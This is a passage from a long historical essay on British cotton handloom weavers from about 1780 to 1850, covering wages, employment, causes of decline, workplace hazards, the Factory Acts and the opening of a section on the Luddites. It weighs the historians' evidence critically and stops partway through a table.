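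British hand weavers found the change harder. Most worked at home, so they had no employer to give them a power loom and keep them on. The mills hired mainly women and teenagers, and needed fewer weavers to make the same amount of cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson write that the power loom displaced several hundred thousand hand weavers, who had few other ways to earn a living, and that a smaller number of mill workers replaced them at lower wages. The skills of fancy-cloth weavers kept their value for longer.

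The higher wages Bessen found went to people with power loom experience. A man who had woven by hand for thirty years could have earned those wages only by starting again in a mill, as a learner on a young woman's pay.

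## Handloom weavers' pay and jobs, 1780 to 1850

In 1806 handloom weavers in the cotton trade earned an average of 240d. (20s.) a week, about twice as much as people who worked in cotton factories. Their average had fallen to 99d. by 1820 and 75d. by 1830. Factory workers' pay hardly changed, from 121d. in 1806 to 124d. in 1820. The figures come from George Henry Wood, who published wage series for the cotton industry in 1910, and Acemoglu and Johnson base their account of the weavers on them. (They write that weavers earned over 25 per cent less than factory workers by 1820. The averages put the gap at 20 per cent, though factory workers did earn 25 per cent more than weavers.)

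### How reliable are the pay figures?

Handloom weavers were paid by the piece, so they had no fixed weekly wage. Wood therefore collected estimates of their earnings made at the time, which Allen notes usually described either a "good" weaver or an "ordinary" one. Actual earnings varied widely with the weaver, the cloth, the town and the time of year.

Weavers also seem to have worked longer as piece rates fell. Accounts usually describe a four-day week during the boom and six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s. If this is right, hourly pay fell even further than weekly pay.

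Many of the figures come from parliamentary inquiries into weavers' petitions for help, and the petitioners had an obvious reason to make their situation look as bad as possible. But the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, writing in 1919, found similar accounts from people who had no sympathy for the weavers.

Allen checked the estimates by calculating weavers' earnings from market prices:

weekly income = (price of a piece − yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven in a week

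Allen estimates that a good weaver earned about as much as a building labourer in the early 1790s. From the late 1790s he earned more than a labourer for about twenty years, and at best two or three times as much, apart from a brief drop after war with France resumed in 1803. Allen finds that these results agree with the contemporary estimates. His method assumes that the weaver always worked the same hours and made the same amount of cloth, so it is better evidence about piece rates than about what weavers took home.

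Wood also recorded earnings near Colne and Oldham, in Lancashire. The Colne figures are for a family of six, three of them children, while the Oldham figures are for one weaver working 63 hours a week.

| Year | Colne family, weekly earnings | Left after loom repairs, rent and similar costs | Oldham weaver, weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1814 | 52s. 0d. | 46s. 9d. | 13s. 9d. |
| 1816 | 26s. 10d. | 21s. 7d. | 9s. 0d. |
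| 1820 | 23s. 4d. | 18s. 1d. | 9s. 0d. |
| 1825 | 19s. 1½d. | 13s. 10½d. | 8s. 9d. |
| 1826 | 11s. 10d. | 7s. 7d. | 6s. 6d. |
| 1830 | 13s. 6d. | 9s. 3d. | 5s. 0d. |
| 1833 | 12s. 0d. | 7s. 9d. | 4s. 6d. |

The Colne family lost almost half its earnings in the first two years. In Oldham, pay fell by about a third between 1814 and 1820, and then halved by 1833.

### What a week's pay would buy

A House of Commons Select Committee, reporting on the weavers' petitions in 1835, measured the fall in pay by how much food a week's earnings would buy. Between 1797 and 1804, a weaver on nearly 27s. a week could buy 100 lb of flour, 142 lb of oatmeal, 826 lb of potatoes or 55 lb of meat. The committee averaged the four weights to get 281 lb. For 1818–25 the average was 63 per cent lower, at 103 lb.

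Potatoes make up nearly three-quarters of the total because they are so cheap and heavy, so this average mostly measures how many potatoes a weaver could afford. The amount of flour a week's pay could buy fell from 100 lb to 48 lb. Overall, weavers' pay seems to have bought between a half and two-thirds less food than before.

*Hand-loom Weavers*, in the parliamentary record Hansard, records that John Maxwell, the MP who argued the weavers' case, told the Commons that a weaver's wages in 1797 had bought 281 lb of flour. Maxwell had misunderstood the measure, and his figure made the weaver seem almost three times as well off as he was. In 1834 the same weaver earned 5s. 6d. a week, although he was working two hours a day longer.

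Acemoglu and Johnson write that real wages (what the pay would buy) fell to about a quarter of their level in the golden age. The size of the fall depends on what weavers earned at the peak. Some made 40s. a week, but the committee's figure is only about 27s. for 1797–1804 and 8s. 9d. for 1818–25, about a third as much in money. Food had also become cheaper. A fall to a quarter may be right for the best-paid weavers, but it is probably too steep for the average.

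By the 1830s many weavers were very poor. Hansard records an MP in 1833 quoting a survey of weavers' homes, which describes thin porridge for breakfast and supper and potatoes for dinner. In one family of five, half a pound of mutton fat had to last five meals. Some households were one or two years behind with the rent.

One MP disputed such accounts, claiming that the distress had nearly passed because pay had risen by 10 to 12 per cent. Another replied, in a debate recorded in Hansard, that weavers of plain cloth cleared only about 4s. a week. At that wage, the rise would be worth about 5d. a week.

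### How many weavers were there?

Wood also estimated how many people worked in the cotton industry. The figures are in thousands.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers | All factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108 | no figure | 60 |
| 1806 | 184 | few | 90 |
| 1813 | 212 | 3 | 107 |
| 1820 | 240 | 11 | 126 |
| 1825 | 240 | 49 | 173 |
| 1831 | 240 | 56 | 187 |
| 1833 | 213 | 75 | 208 |
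| 1835 | 188 | no figure | 220 |
| 1839 | 135 | no figure | 259 |
| 1850 | 40 | no figure | 331 |
| 1862 | 3 | no figure | 452 |

Wood's early figures for the number of handloom weavers rise by exactly 4,000 a year from 1801 to 1820 and then stay at 240,000 until 1831, so Wood must have had only a few estimates and drawn a straight line between them. Other estimates for the early 1830s range from 200,000 to 250,000. MPs spoke of 800,000 or even a million, but they were probably including weavers' families and people who wove other kinds of cloth.

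The number of handloom weavers fell by 200,000 between 1831 and 1850, a drop much too large to be explained by errors in the figures. Factories added 144,000 workers of all kinds over the same period, so total employment in cotton fell from 427,000 to 371,000, even though the industry was making far more cloth.

### Why pay fell before 1820

In 1820 there was still only about one power loom for every seventeen handloom weavers, yet hand weavers' pay had already more than halved.

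Much of the fall came even earlier. Acemoglu and Johnson put the average pay of all cotton workers in 1815 at 150d. a week, which implies that handloom weavers earned about 165d. Weavers' pay had therefore fallen by roughly 75d. since 1806, slightly more than half of the total fall by 1820. In 1813 there were only 2,400 power looms in the country.

*The Industrial Revolution* cites a piece of cloth that took two weeks to weave and paid 50s. in 1797 but only 18s. in 1808, although masters had made the piece longer in the meantime. The 1808 price works out at 9s. a week, well below Wood's average for 1806, so either 1808 was an unusually bad year or this cloth was unusually badly paid. In either case, the power loom had almost no effect on the price. The same history concludes that the power loom also had almost no part in the distress of 1813, when 10,000 weavers went on strike, because the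 machine was still at an early stage of development.

**Easy entry** is a better explanation. High pay during the boom drew so many people out of farm work that farmers had to raise wages to keep their labourers. Tilly (1994), in *Connections*, adds that Irish migrants and weavers of wool and linen also moved into cotton. She quotes a traveller who said in 1811 that there were "too many labourers" and that the only remedy was for fewer young men to take up weaving.

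People kept joining the trade while pay was falling because a weaver still earned more than a factory worker until 1815, and because weavers' children could learn at home on the family's loom.

Crowding does not fully explain the fall in weavers' pay between 1815 and 1820. Imports of raw cotton rose by half in those years, while Wood's estimate of the number of weavers rose by only about 9 per cent. Demand for weavers should have grown, but their pay fell by another 40 per cent. Some of the yarn went to weavers abroad, and British weavers may have made more cloth by working longer hours. Wood's estimate also assumes steady growth, and far more people may have joined the trade than it allows.

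War accounts for some of the worst years. Napoleon closed much of Europe to British goods from 1806, and an American embargo stopped most trade with the United States from the end of 1807 until 1809. Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c* records that a Commons committee considered petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Paisley in 1811. But pay kept falling after 1815, when it should have recovered if war had been the main problem.

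Peace also sent large numbers of soldiers and sailors home to look for work. Weaving was an obvious choice for men who needed to earn quickly, and their arrival may have pushed down pay. The timing fits the sudden fall in Colne between 1814 and 1816, but Wood's employment figures cannot confirm this explanation because they follow a straight line, which would hide any sudden rush into the trade.

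Weavers often blamed falling pay on employers who cut rates. In 1834 petitioners complained that any one man could reduce wages and "all the other manufacturers must follow", according to Hansard. Turner describes the same process in East Lancashire, where putters-out undercut one another and passed the lower prices on to weavers. This competition explains how pay fell, but masters could cut rates only because enough weavers would accept less.

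One pay cut could also lead to another, because weavers who earned less per piece worked longer to make up the money, which put more cloth on the market and lowered its price. One MP in the debate on Maxwell's motion described weavers working very long hours and producing a glut that left them worse off.

The 1835 committee gave five causes for the weavers' distress:

- more machinery
- heavy taxes left over from the war
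- changes to the currency, which made those taxes harder to pay
- exports of British yarn, which supplied foreign competitors
- competition between employers working for low profits

Taxes and the currency may have made weavers poorer, but they cannot explain why weavers' wages fell so much. Factory workers paid the same taxes in the same currency, and their money wages stayed at about 120d.

### What changed after 1820

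Historians disagree about how much of this decline the power loom caused. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), dated the steady fall in pay from about 1805. He stressed that older, skilled weavers had lost their separate standing as many newcomers joined the trade, and that all weavers depended on merchants who could cut their rates. Duncan Bythell, who thought plain weaving an easy trade, found a "spectacular" fall in rates between the 1790s and the 1830s. He dated the wide use of power looms to the 1820s, so the fall began long before they were widely used.

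E. H. Hunt, in a 1981 history of British labour, argued instead that effective power weaving after 1820 "most decisively forced down wages". Allen also writes that wages collapsed in the 1820s, though he says elsewhere that weavers' fortunes worsened after Waterloo, in 1815. Acemoglu and Johnson link the fall in wages between 1806 and 1820 to the growing use of power looms in the 1810s.

Wood's pay series fits Thompson's and Bythell's accounts better. About 85 per cent of the fall in weekly pay between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures make it hard to blame the power loom for most of the fall up to 1820.

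The few power looms in use in the late 1810s could have affected hand weavers' pay, even though mills made little of the country's cloth. By then the machines were fast enough that a rise in the price of cloth would have encouraged mill owners to install more of them, which would have limited any recovery in pay. This argument is much weaker for the years before 1815, when hardly anyone used a power loom commercially.

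After 1820 the power loom became the main reason why pay, already low, kept falling. Mills could sell plain cloth at lower and lower prices, which merchants who used home weavers had to match. In 1827 a report by Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration, reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (2017), described the change from handlooms to power looms as "gradual but certain".

At first the cotton industry grew fast enough to keep both hand looms and power looms in use. Imports of raw cotton rose by almost three-quarters between 1820 and 1830, and mills wove much of the additional cloth. This probably explains why the number of hand weavers stayed roughly steady through the 1820s while their pay fell.

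Slumps then did lasting damage to hand weavers' earnings. A financial crisis in late 1825 led to a depression that continued into 1827. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* puts weekly pay in east Lancashire at 5s. to 8s. in 1826, and estimates that between half and three-quarters of the hand weavers had too little work or none. Galbi's *Through Eyes in the Storm* (1996) reports that piece rates fell by 33 per cent in 1826 and by another 29 per cent in 1829. In Colne, family earnings had recovered to 28s. in both 1818 and 1821, but they never rose above 15s. after 1826.

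Most workers in Oldham were handloom weavers working at home until the late 1820s, but by 1840 most were not, according to *John Foster's Class Struggle and the Industrial Revolution* in New Left Review.

### Why so many weavers stayed

From about 1816 the average factory worker earned more than the average handloom weaver, but a weaver could not count on earning that average by moving to a factory. It covered men who ran spinning mules as well as women and children in other jobs. A middle-aged weaver had little chance of becoming a mule spinner, and owners of power-loom sheds mainly wanted women and teenagers.

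Factories also offered too few jobs. Between 1806 and 1820 cotton factories added only 36,000 workers of all kinds. Bythell thought people could not leave handloom weaving quickly until factory work expanded in the 1820s.

Maxwell told the Commons that weavers could not find other work. He said that farming already had more labourers than it needed, and that unions in other trades kept weavers out because newcomers would bring down wages. He was arguing for a law to help the weavers, but his point about unions is believable, since a skilled trade had good reason to fear an influx of very poor men.

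Some historians put more weight on what weavers wanted. David Landes wrote of the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. Thompson thought they held out until poverty left them no choice. He described families who could talk and sing as they worked and sit down to meals together when they chose. Weavers also lost status by going into the mill, because people associated early factories with pauper children.

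Both explanations are probably right for different people and different years. In 1815 few weavers could have found a factory job even if they had wanted one. By the 1830s factories had many more jobs, so dislike of the mill may have mattered more, especially to men who could expect only badly paid work there.

Poor relief helped some weavers to keep weaving. Parish officials worked out what an industrious weaver could earn at the current rate and added an allowance. This kept families fed, but it may also have made it easier for merchants to pay less.

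Wood's figures show the number of handloom weavers falling by 44 per cent between 1831 and 1839, much too fast for old age alone to explain. Many must have found other work, though some of those who stayed may well have died young. Thompson argued that the trade disappeared because weavers died, some of them early, and nobody replaced them, but later historians have disputed this.

### How families adapted

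In 1989, John Lyons published a study of how weavers' families in Lancashire responded to falling pay. Women and children made up most of the early factory workforce, so a family could send some members to the mill while the father stayed at his loom.

Tilly also describes wives and children finding jobs in spinning mills or power-loom sheds, while men were less likely to change their work, partly because some districts had few jobs for them. An official wrote in 1840 that a weaver's wife and children usually contributed "very materially to their own support". Families with both factory and handloom income managed better than those that depended on handlooms alone.

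In some places handloom and power-loom weaving were close together. In 1851 Tockholes, a scattered settlement south of Blackburn, still had rows of cottages with loom-shops, as well as a power-loom factory and some small coal mines, according to the British Association for Local History's *Children At School And Work*.

In Galbi's account, Mary Hootton, a Wigan weaver and her family's only adult earner, made 5s. a week in a dandy-loom shed in about 1831. Twelve pounds of oatmeal cost 1s. 10d., a single worker's rent and taxes about 1s. 6d., and fuel, soap and candles 1s. 2d., which left 6d. for everything else. By 1833 her earnings had fallen to 3s. a week, partly because of personal troubles, but the parish refused to help her because she had a wage.

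Mary had already sent her daughter Ellen to a spinning mill. Ellen said she was seven when she started, while Mary said she was nearly nine. Ellen worked without pay for the first twenty weeks while she learned. She then earned 10½d. a week, and later up to 2s. 7½d. A girl who could manage two full sides of a spinning machine earned 3s. 6d., more than Mary earned at the loom.

*Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) matched cotton factories' records of individual children to the 1851 census and found that the census under-reported their factory employment by a third. Families may therefore have depended on children's wages even more than the official figures suggest.

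A weaver's own earnings can give a misleading idea of how the household lived. A man on 6s. a week with three children working in the mill was much better off than a man on the same pay who lived alone.

### Did pay rise for other workers?

Weavers, or at least their children, might eventually have gained if the new machinery had raised wages elsewhere. Economic historians largely agree about workers' money wages in this period but disagree, mainly, about prices.

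Charles Feinstein estimated in 1998 that average real wages in Britain rose by only 12 per cent between 1780 and 1840. For 1815 to 1851, Clark finds a rise of 51 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in Feinstein's series and 25 per cent in Allen's. An important part of the dispute is how to measure the price of bread. Clark works it out from the price of wheat because he suspects the quality of loaves changed. Allen uses the prices shops charged for a standard loaf, whose quality was defined by law. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's method, which seems reasonable since it relies on what people actually paid.

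Kelly and colleagues instead used farm wages to estimate that real wages nationally rose by 8 per cent between 1770 and 1833 using Allen's prices, or 13 per cent using Clark's. They also found that farm wages rose faster in the north than in the south, so workers near the cotton districts may have done better than the national average.

Weavers' real pay fell sharply on either measure of prices. Other workers gained little over the same period. Average real wages hardly rose until well into the 1810s by Clark's estimates, or until the middle or late 1820s by Feinstein's and Allen's. Coal miners' money earnings were about the same in 1822 as in 1800.

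Allen finds that the real pay of building labourers in Lancashire rose steadily, and that by the middle of the century they earned three or four times as much as the remaining hand weavers. For the country as a whole, historians agree that real wages were rising steadily from the middle or late 1830s, by which time weavers were leaving the handloom in large numbers.

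## Injury and illness in the home workshop and the weaving shed

By the 1830s a weaver could probably earn more in a mill than at home, but the mill had hazards that a cottage did not. Much of the best-known testimony about those hazards comes from people who were not weavers. Spartacus Educational's *Factory Accidents* collects several examples. Mary Richards, a workhouse girl not quite ten years old, was tending a drawing frame, which prepares cotton for spinning, when a shaft caught her apron and whirled her round until her bones broke. John Allett saw a belt drag a child who was preparing wool into the machinery. Joseph Hebergam of Huddersfield, who had spun worsted since he was seven according to History Workshop, told MPs in 1832 that mill work had weakened his knees and ankles.

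None of them was weaving. The table compares a handloom weaver, a power-loom weaver and someone who worked elsewhere in a cotton mill, such as a carder or spinner.

| Hazard | Handloom weaver at home | Power-loom weaver | Worker elsewhere in the mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead shafts and belts | None | Yes | Yes |
| Moving machinery | Light parts, which the weaver moved | Shuttle, batten and gears, which the engine moved | Gears, rollers and moving frames |
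| Noise | One loom or a few | Often a hundred looms or more | Loud |
| Dust | Some | Some, partly from paste on the warp | Worst where people handled raw cotton |
| Damp air | Common in cellars | Common | Depended on the process |
| Hours | The weaver's choice, but very long by the 1830s | Fixed and long | Fixed and long |
| Hunger | Common by the 1830s | Less likely | Less likely |

### Shafts and belts

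The shafts that carried power through a mill usually ran below the ceiling, and drums on them drove the machines' leather belts, called straps. Hansard's *Factories Bill*, the record of an 1856 Commons debate, describes several accidents caused by this machinery.

A turning shaft could catch a sleeve or neckcloth, wind it up and pull the wearer in. In October 1855 Michael Lacey was standing on a ladder in a spinning mill near Wigan, holding a strap clear of a shaft that turned 160 times a minute. He reached out to throw an apple stalk at some girls, and the shaft caught his sleeve and killed him.

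Straps were dangerous even when the shaft itself was out of reach. If a strap slipped off its drum, it could fall onto the bare shaft and coil tightly round it, and anyone holding the strap went up with it. Luke Carter, an eighteen-year-old who minded a spinning mule, died this way while helping to mend a strap. The shaft was nearly eight and a half feet from the floor. *Household Words*, the weekly magazine that Charles Dickens edited, reported accidents at almost fifteen feet. (Dickens Journals Online reproduces its articles.)

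A simple device, the strap-hook, could prevent this. It stuck out beside the drum, so a strap that came off landed on the hook and hung there harmlessly.

Every power loom had its own belt, but the people most at risk were probably those who mended belts or put them back on, often while the shaft was still turning. Overlookers and mechanics seem to have done most of this work. In 1856 a boy of about sixteen in Bradford tried it while the overlooker was away, at a drum where the owners had forgotten to fit a strap-hook. The belt dragged him round and beat him against the ceiling.

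Speakers in Parliament disagreed about who was most in danger, according to Hansard. One speaker in the Commons thought women had the most accidents because machinery caught their clothes as they walked past. In the Lords, the factory reformer Lord Shaftesbury said that nobody was more exposed than "half grown-up lads".

### The loom itself

A deflected shuttle could fly out of a power loom and hit the weaver or somebody at the next loom, and its pointed end could blind an eye. A handloom's shuttle could also fly out, but the weaver's arm drove it with less force and fewer people stood nearby. The accident totals from the 1850s list injuries by part of the body instead of by machine, so they don't show how often shuttles injured people.

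Cleaning was also dangerous, because cotton fluff collected among the gears, and moving gears could catch a hand or rag between their teeth. Stopping the machine removed the danger but reduced output, so weavers on piece rates lost pay. From 1844 the law forbade children and young people to clean mill machinery in motion, according to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*, but adult weavers had no such protection.

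### Noise

Deafness is the injury with the clearest link to power-loom weaving. The shuttle slammed into its box each time it crossed the loom, and a shed might hold hundreds of looms running at once.

Kell, Pearson and colleagues studied women in Dundee who had woven jute, a coarse fibre used for sacking, in noise of about 100 dBA (decibels adjusted for how people hear). Each had been a weaver for at least twenty years. The researchers compared 96 weavers with 96 women of about the same age, around 65 on average, who had not worked in noise. They left out people whose hearing had suffered for other reasons.

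| | Weavers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Had difficulty understanding family and friends | 77 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Had difficulty understanding strangers | 80 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Had difficulty at public meetings or in church | 72 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Thought their own hearing was below normal | 81 per cent | 5 per cent |

Hearing tests also showed a large difference between the groups. Only 9 per cent of the weavers had a hearing aid, and 5 per cent used one regularly. Eight per cent had a telephone, compared with 58 per cent of the other women. Income may explain some of the telephone gap, because the researchers matched the groups only by age, but it could hardly explain why so many weavers struggled to follow a conversation.

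The Dundee women worked in the twentieth century, and nobody could measure the noise of a weaving shed in 1830. Early power looms ran more slowly than later ones, so they struck fewer blows a minute. Many early weavers also left the mill after a few years and probably lost less of their hearing than women who stayed for decades.

*Workplace Health and Gender among Cotton Workers in America and Britain, c.1880s–1940s* (Greenlees, 2016) describes how weavers communicated over the noise by reading lips, using hand signs or shouting into each other's ears. Many did not think the noise was dangerous, partly because their hearing faded slowly and their neighbours were used to deafness. In 1935 a British government research board concluded that partial deafness was "the only effective protection which the individual can acquire" against the effects of the noise. For people who were already deaf,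 a weaving shed could be a good place to work. In surveys that began in 1844, the Yorkshire Institution for the Deaf and Dumb found that some of its former pupils had become power-loom weavers.

### Dust, steam and the weaver's mouth

Cotton dust was thickest where people opened and carded the raw cotton. Breathing it for years could cause byssinosis, a disease that gradually reduces how much air the lungs can hold. The disease had no medical name until the late 1880s, and Greenlees notes that doctors had trouble telling it from bronchitis well into the twentieth century. There is therefore no reliable count of cases from the early mills.

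Weavers handled cleaner cotton, but the paste on their warps rubbed off as dust. In 1871 weavers at Todmorden, on the border of Lancashire and Yorkshire, complained to Parliament about the paste and the damp air. *‘The dangers attending these conditions are evident’* (Greenlees, 2013) is about the damp air. Dry cotton thread breaks easily, so mills put trays of water under the looms and later sprayed steam into the sheds. By the 1880s some sheds were hot, wet and badly ventilated.

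Blackburn's medical officer, Dr Stephenson, told an official inquiry in 1897 that steaming contributed to the "wholesale slaughter" of the town's people. In the 1880s, Blackburn had 21.3 deaths a year per 1,000 people and the neighbouring weaving town of Burnley had 21.6, compared with 19.5 in England and Wales. But these rates include infants and people who never entered a mill. Poverty was also widespread in both towns, and Burnley had much bad housing.

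In 1924 and 1925, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill compared sickness among weavers in steamed and unsteamed sheds and found no difference. This was a better test than earlier studies, which used death records and missed many weavers because most were women and their death certificates did not always give their job. But some of the unsteamed sheds were naturally humid, so Hill's study is weak evidence that damp air was harmless.

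To thread a new bobbin, many weavers put their lips to a small hole in the shuttle and sucked the end of the thread through, which they called kissing the shuttle. They breathed in dust as they did so, and people feared that weavers who shared shuttles could pass on tuberculosis. At the rate that shuttles ran empty at Lowell in 1835, a weaver with two looms would have threaded a shuttle well over a hundred times in a twelve-hour day. Massachusetts banned suction shuttles in 1911.

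### Illness at home

Home weavers had no shafts, belts or steam jets, but many worked in damp cellars because the moist air kept the paste on their warps from drying out. Unlike mill workers, they and the children who wound their bobbins often lived in the building where they worked.

The work was also tiring. The weaver sat leaning towards the cloth and moved hands and feet at every pick. In the 1830s, a good weaver who kept up 65 picks a minute through a fourteen-hour day would have pulled the batten more than 50,000 times.

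Hand-weaving families who lived on thin porridge and potatoes in 1833 must have been less able to resist disease. Their poor diet came from low piece rates rather than the handloom itself, since hand weavers in the 1790s had worked the same kind of loom and eaten well.

It is hard to say how often home weavers fell ill or hurt themselves. Factory inspectors had no authority over cottages, so nobody reported cottage weavers' injuries to them.

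### Did work or poverty do more harm?

Poor people in mill towns worked long hours, breathed smoke and lived in crowded houses. Kirby (2013) studied child workers between 1780 and 1850 and argued that their surroundings caused most of their health problems. In his view, many children were already in poor health when they started work because of bad food, pollution or the loss of a parent. He also suggested that employers may have preferred small or disabled children for light jobs, which would make it seem as if the mill had stunted them. He distrusted much of the medical evidence given to Parliament because many of the doctors had little experience of industrial illness and readily blamed the work.

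Raw cotton could carry harmful substances. Kirby links a decline in "mill fevers" to manufacturers buying less cotton from the West Indies and more from North America, whose cotton was less likely to be contaminated.

Levene (2019), reviewing Kirby's *Child workers and industrial health in Britain 1780-1850*, found the general argument convincing up to a point. But she doubted that so many children could have been disabled before they started work, because much of it required them to stand upright and carry loads. Her objection is strong. Hebergam, for example, told MPs that his legs grew weak after six months of work.

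Kirby's argument is a good reason not to blame the mill for every sick child in a mill town. It applies much less to deafness, or to accidents such as being pulled into a shaft, because bad housing did not cause them.

### What the Factory Acts required

The UK Parliament's *Labour of Children, etc., in Factories Act 1833* barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week and those under eighteen to 69. It also created a small body of inspectors. One of them, Leonard Horner, served until 1859, mainly in Lancashire. Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, calls him the most impressive of the first inspectors.

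Parliament ignored a Royal Commission's advice on fencing machinery and left the subject out of the 1833 Act. The commission had just reported that serious accidents were common in many mills, and that careful owners had shown they could be prevented. Some owners refused to help pay for an injured child's treatment on the grounds that the child had been careless. The commissioners rejected this excuse because nobody could expect a child to be constantly cautious. The Act did include a clause about working time lost when an accident stopped the engine or main shafting.

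The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844* cut children's work to six and a half hours a day, with three hours of school. It also limited the working day to twelve hours for people aged 13 to 18 and, for the first time, for women, so most power-loom weavers had a legal limit on their hours. Inspectors could enter any part of a factory while people were working there and question anyone they found, but they lost their power to act as magistrates.

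The 1844 Act required owners to fence the steam engine, the waterwheel and every part of the "mill-gearing", meaning the shafts, drums and pulleys that carried power to the machines. Looms and other machines came under a separate rule. If an inspector thought one was dangerous, he gave the owner notice, and the owner could ask for arbitration. By 1856 owners had asked for arbitration only seventeen times and had lost fourteen times, according to Hansard. An owner who ignored the result faced a penalty only if somebody got hurt.

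The fine for leaving mill-gearing unfenced was only £2 to £5, less than the £5 to £20 for some other dangerous machinery. An accident could bring a larger fine, but *Household Words* complained that one firm paid only £10 after a woman died in its mill.

### How mill owners resisted

For about ten years inspectors generally did not enforce the law on shafts more than seven feet from the floor. The accidents continued, and in January 1854 the inspectors announced that they would enforce it on every shaft. A deputation of mill owners went to London and told Lord Palmerston, the Home Secretary, that the high shafts were harmless and that enclosing them would be expensive and could start fires. Palmerston suspended the order and suggested strap-hooks and other precautions instead. Within about a week of the meeting, according to an MP in the 1856 debate, an accident tore off a man's arm in a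 mill owned by the brother of one of the deputation.

Few owners took the suggestions, so in January 1855 the government told inspectors to start prosecuting. The owners formed the National Association of Factory Occupiers, which agreed in March to raise at least £5,000 through a levy on each mill's horsepower, to defend members in court and pay their penalties, according to *Household Words*. That August, the association dropped the promise to pay penalties, after the magazine had drawn attention to it.

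The owners had some reason to complain about the inspectors. In January 1855 Horner warned that strap-hooks alone were not enough, but in March 1856 the inspectors said they would accept them for shafts above seven feet. Most Yorkshire mills had already put up the hooks. *Household Words* noted that the inspector there had reported six months without an accident caused by a strap coiling round a shaft. William Fairbairn, a leading engineer, had predicted that the hooks would make shafts more dangerous, but the inspectors' experience suggests that he was wrong.

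Both sides could find evidence for their case in the cost of enclosing shafts completely. *Household Words* gave three examples from Scotland, where owners had spent £6 on 350 feet of shafting, £8 4s. on 251 feet and £16 4s. on 324 feet. That is about 4d. to 12d. a foot, which a small mill could easily afford. But Lord Derby told the Lords that some mills had eight or nine miles of shafts. At the same prices, enclosing eight miles would have cost roughly £700 to £2,100. Strap-hooks at each drum made much more sense for a mill of that size.

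### The argument over 4,000 accidents

In 1855 the association's chairman complained that critics gave the number of factory accidents without the number of workers. According to *Household Words*, he put the total at about 4,000 accidents and 42 deaths a year among 700,000 people. That is about one accident a year for every 175 workers and one death for every 17,000.

The death rate was about 6 per 100,000 workers a year. Over thirty years, the accident rate would come to about one accident for every six workers. The figures cover spinners and carders as well as weavers in all the textile factories that inspectors visited, so they do not give a rate for weaving alone.

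*Household Words* replied that arithmetic could not justify a preventable accident. It pointed out that murder and burglary were also rare, but nobody suggested abolishing the police. This was a fair answer to the chairman's conclusion, but his calculation was still useful because a rate, unlike a count of accidents, allows factories to be compared with other workplaces.

The owners made a weaker comparison using coroners' records. According to a speech quoted in *Household Words*, only 29 of 858 fatal accidents in the factory districts had happened in factories. The other deaths could have happened anywhere else, to people of any age, so the figures are little help in judging the risk of working in a mill.

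Harriet Martineau, a well-known writer on political economy, took the owners' side in *The factory controversy* (1855), a pamphlet that the association published. *Household Words* had written that "deadly shafts" killed or injured 2,000 people a year. Martineau answered that shafts killed about twelve. She added that most registered accidents were trivial, and that 700 were only cut fingers. She thought the ordinary courts could deal with real negligence without a special law for factories.

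In its reply, *Household Words* counted 39 deaths in the latest year, because it included all factory machinery. The same returns listed about 560 people who had lost a hand or, more often, part of one, and 470 with broken bones. Together these were about a quarter of the 4,000 accidents. Martineau was right that most accidents were less serious, but a thousand severe injuries a year were not trivial.

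She was also wrong to compare her count of deaths with a figure that included injuries. But *Household Words* had blamed shafts for far too many accidents. In 1854 it attributed three years of accidents, including 106 deaths and 1,287 lost fingers, to the decision not to fence shafts more than seven feet above the floor. Most people who lost a finger in a mill probably lost it in a machine rather than an overhead shaft.

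Both sides relied on official returns, which probably missed many injuries. Mill owners had to report accidents themselves, and a report could lead to a prosecution. The inspectors could not check every mill, since the Yorkshire inspector's district alone had 2,000 factories.

Testimony from 1819 also suggests that the official rate was too low, at least for children. Michael Ward, a Manchester doctor, had visited a school where 106 of the pupils worked in factories, and 47 of them had injuries from machinery. At the official rate of one accident a year for every 175 workers, 106 children would have had only about three accidents in five years. Ward probably counted small injuries that owners did not have to report, and mills may have become safer by 1855, but these explanations would have to account for a very large difference.

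Deaths were harder to leave out of the records because they usually led to an inquest. *Factory fatalities and regulation in Britain, 1878-1913* (Bartrip and Fenn, 1988) covers deaths in a later period. Counts of deaths and accidents omit workers who slowly lost their hearing or became short of breath.

### The Act of 1856

Judges disagreed about what "securely fenced" meant. One ruled that a shaft out of reach was fenced by its height, but the Court of Queen's Bench decided that owners had to fence every shaft, however high. The association then asked Parliament to change the law, and the Commons supported its bill by 207 votes to 50.

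According to the encyclopaedia article *Factory bill*, the new Act required owners to fence only the gearing that women, young people and children were likely to touch. Disputes about other gearing went to arbitration, as disputes about machines already did. Lord Derby pointed out that the bill also closed a gap in the old law by penalising owners who lost an arbitration and did nothing, even if nobody had been hurt.

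Women at the looms kept most of their protection, while men over eighteen lost the most. These included the men who climbed ladders to refit straps, who probably ran the greatest risk.

### How dangerous was weaving?

In 1914 the British government classed work in cotton factories as a "dangerous" trade. Greenlees points out that cotton workers had fewer injuries and deaths than workers in many other industries, and that the classification reflected the risks to their health. A year later an official board in Massachusetts ranked cotton as the state's second most dangerous industry, after iron and steel.

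The strongest evidence that weaving was dangerous is the damage the noise did to people's hearing. The evidence on lungs is weaker because weavers breathed less dust than carders and the studies of steaming were inconclusive. Serious accidents happened in weaving sheds, but the most horrific reports are mainly about spinning-mill workers and people working on shafts and straps. Power-loom weavers were probably safer than either group, though none of the surviving figures here list them separately.

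A young woman weaving in a mill was in more danger from machinery than a handloom weaver, but she was not necessarily less healthy. By the 1830s, a handloom weaver who worked 14 hours a day in a damp cellar and lived on potatoes may well have been in worse health than she was. She probably kept most of her hearing if she left the mill after a few years, but after decades there she would probably struggle to follow a conversation with her own family.

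## Who the Luddites were and what they broke

Most Luddites were not weavers, and most of their attacks were on machines other than looms. The Luddites belonged to three regional movements that began in different trades and had different aims.

| | East Midlands | West Riding of Yorkshire | Lancashire and Cheshire |
|---|---|---|---|
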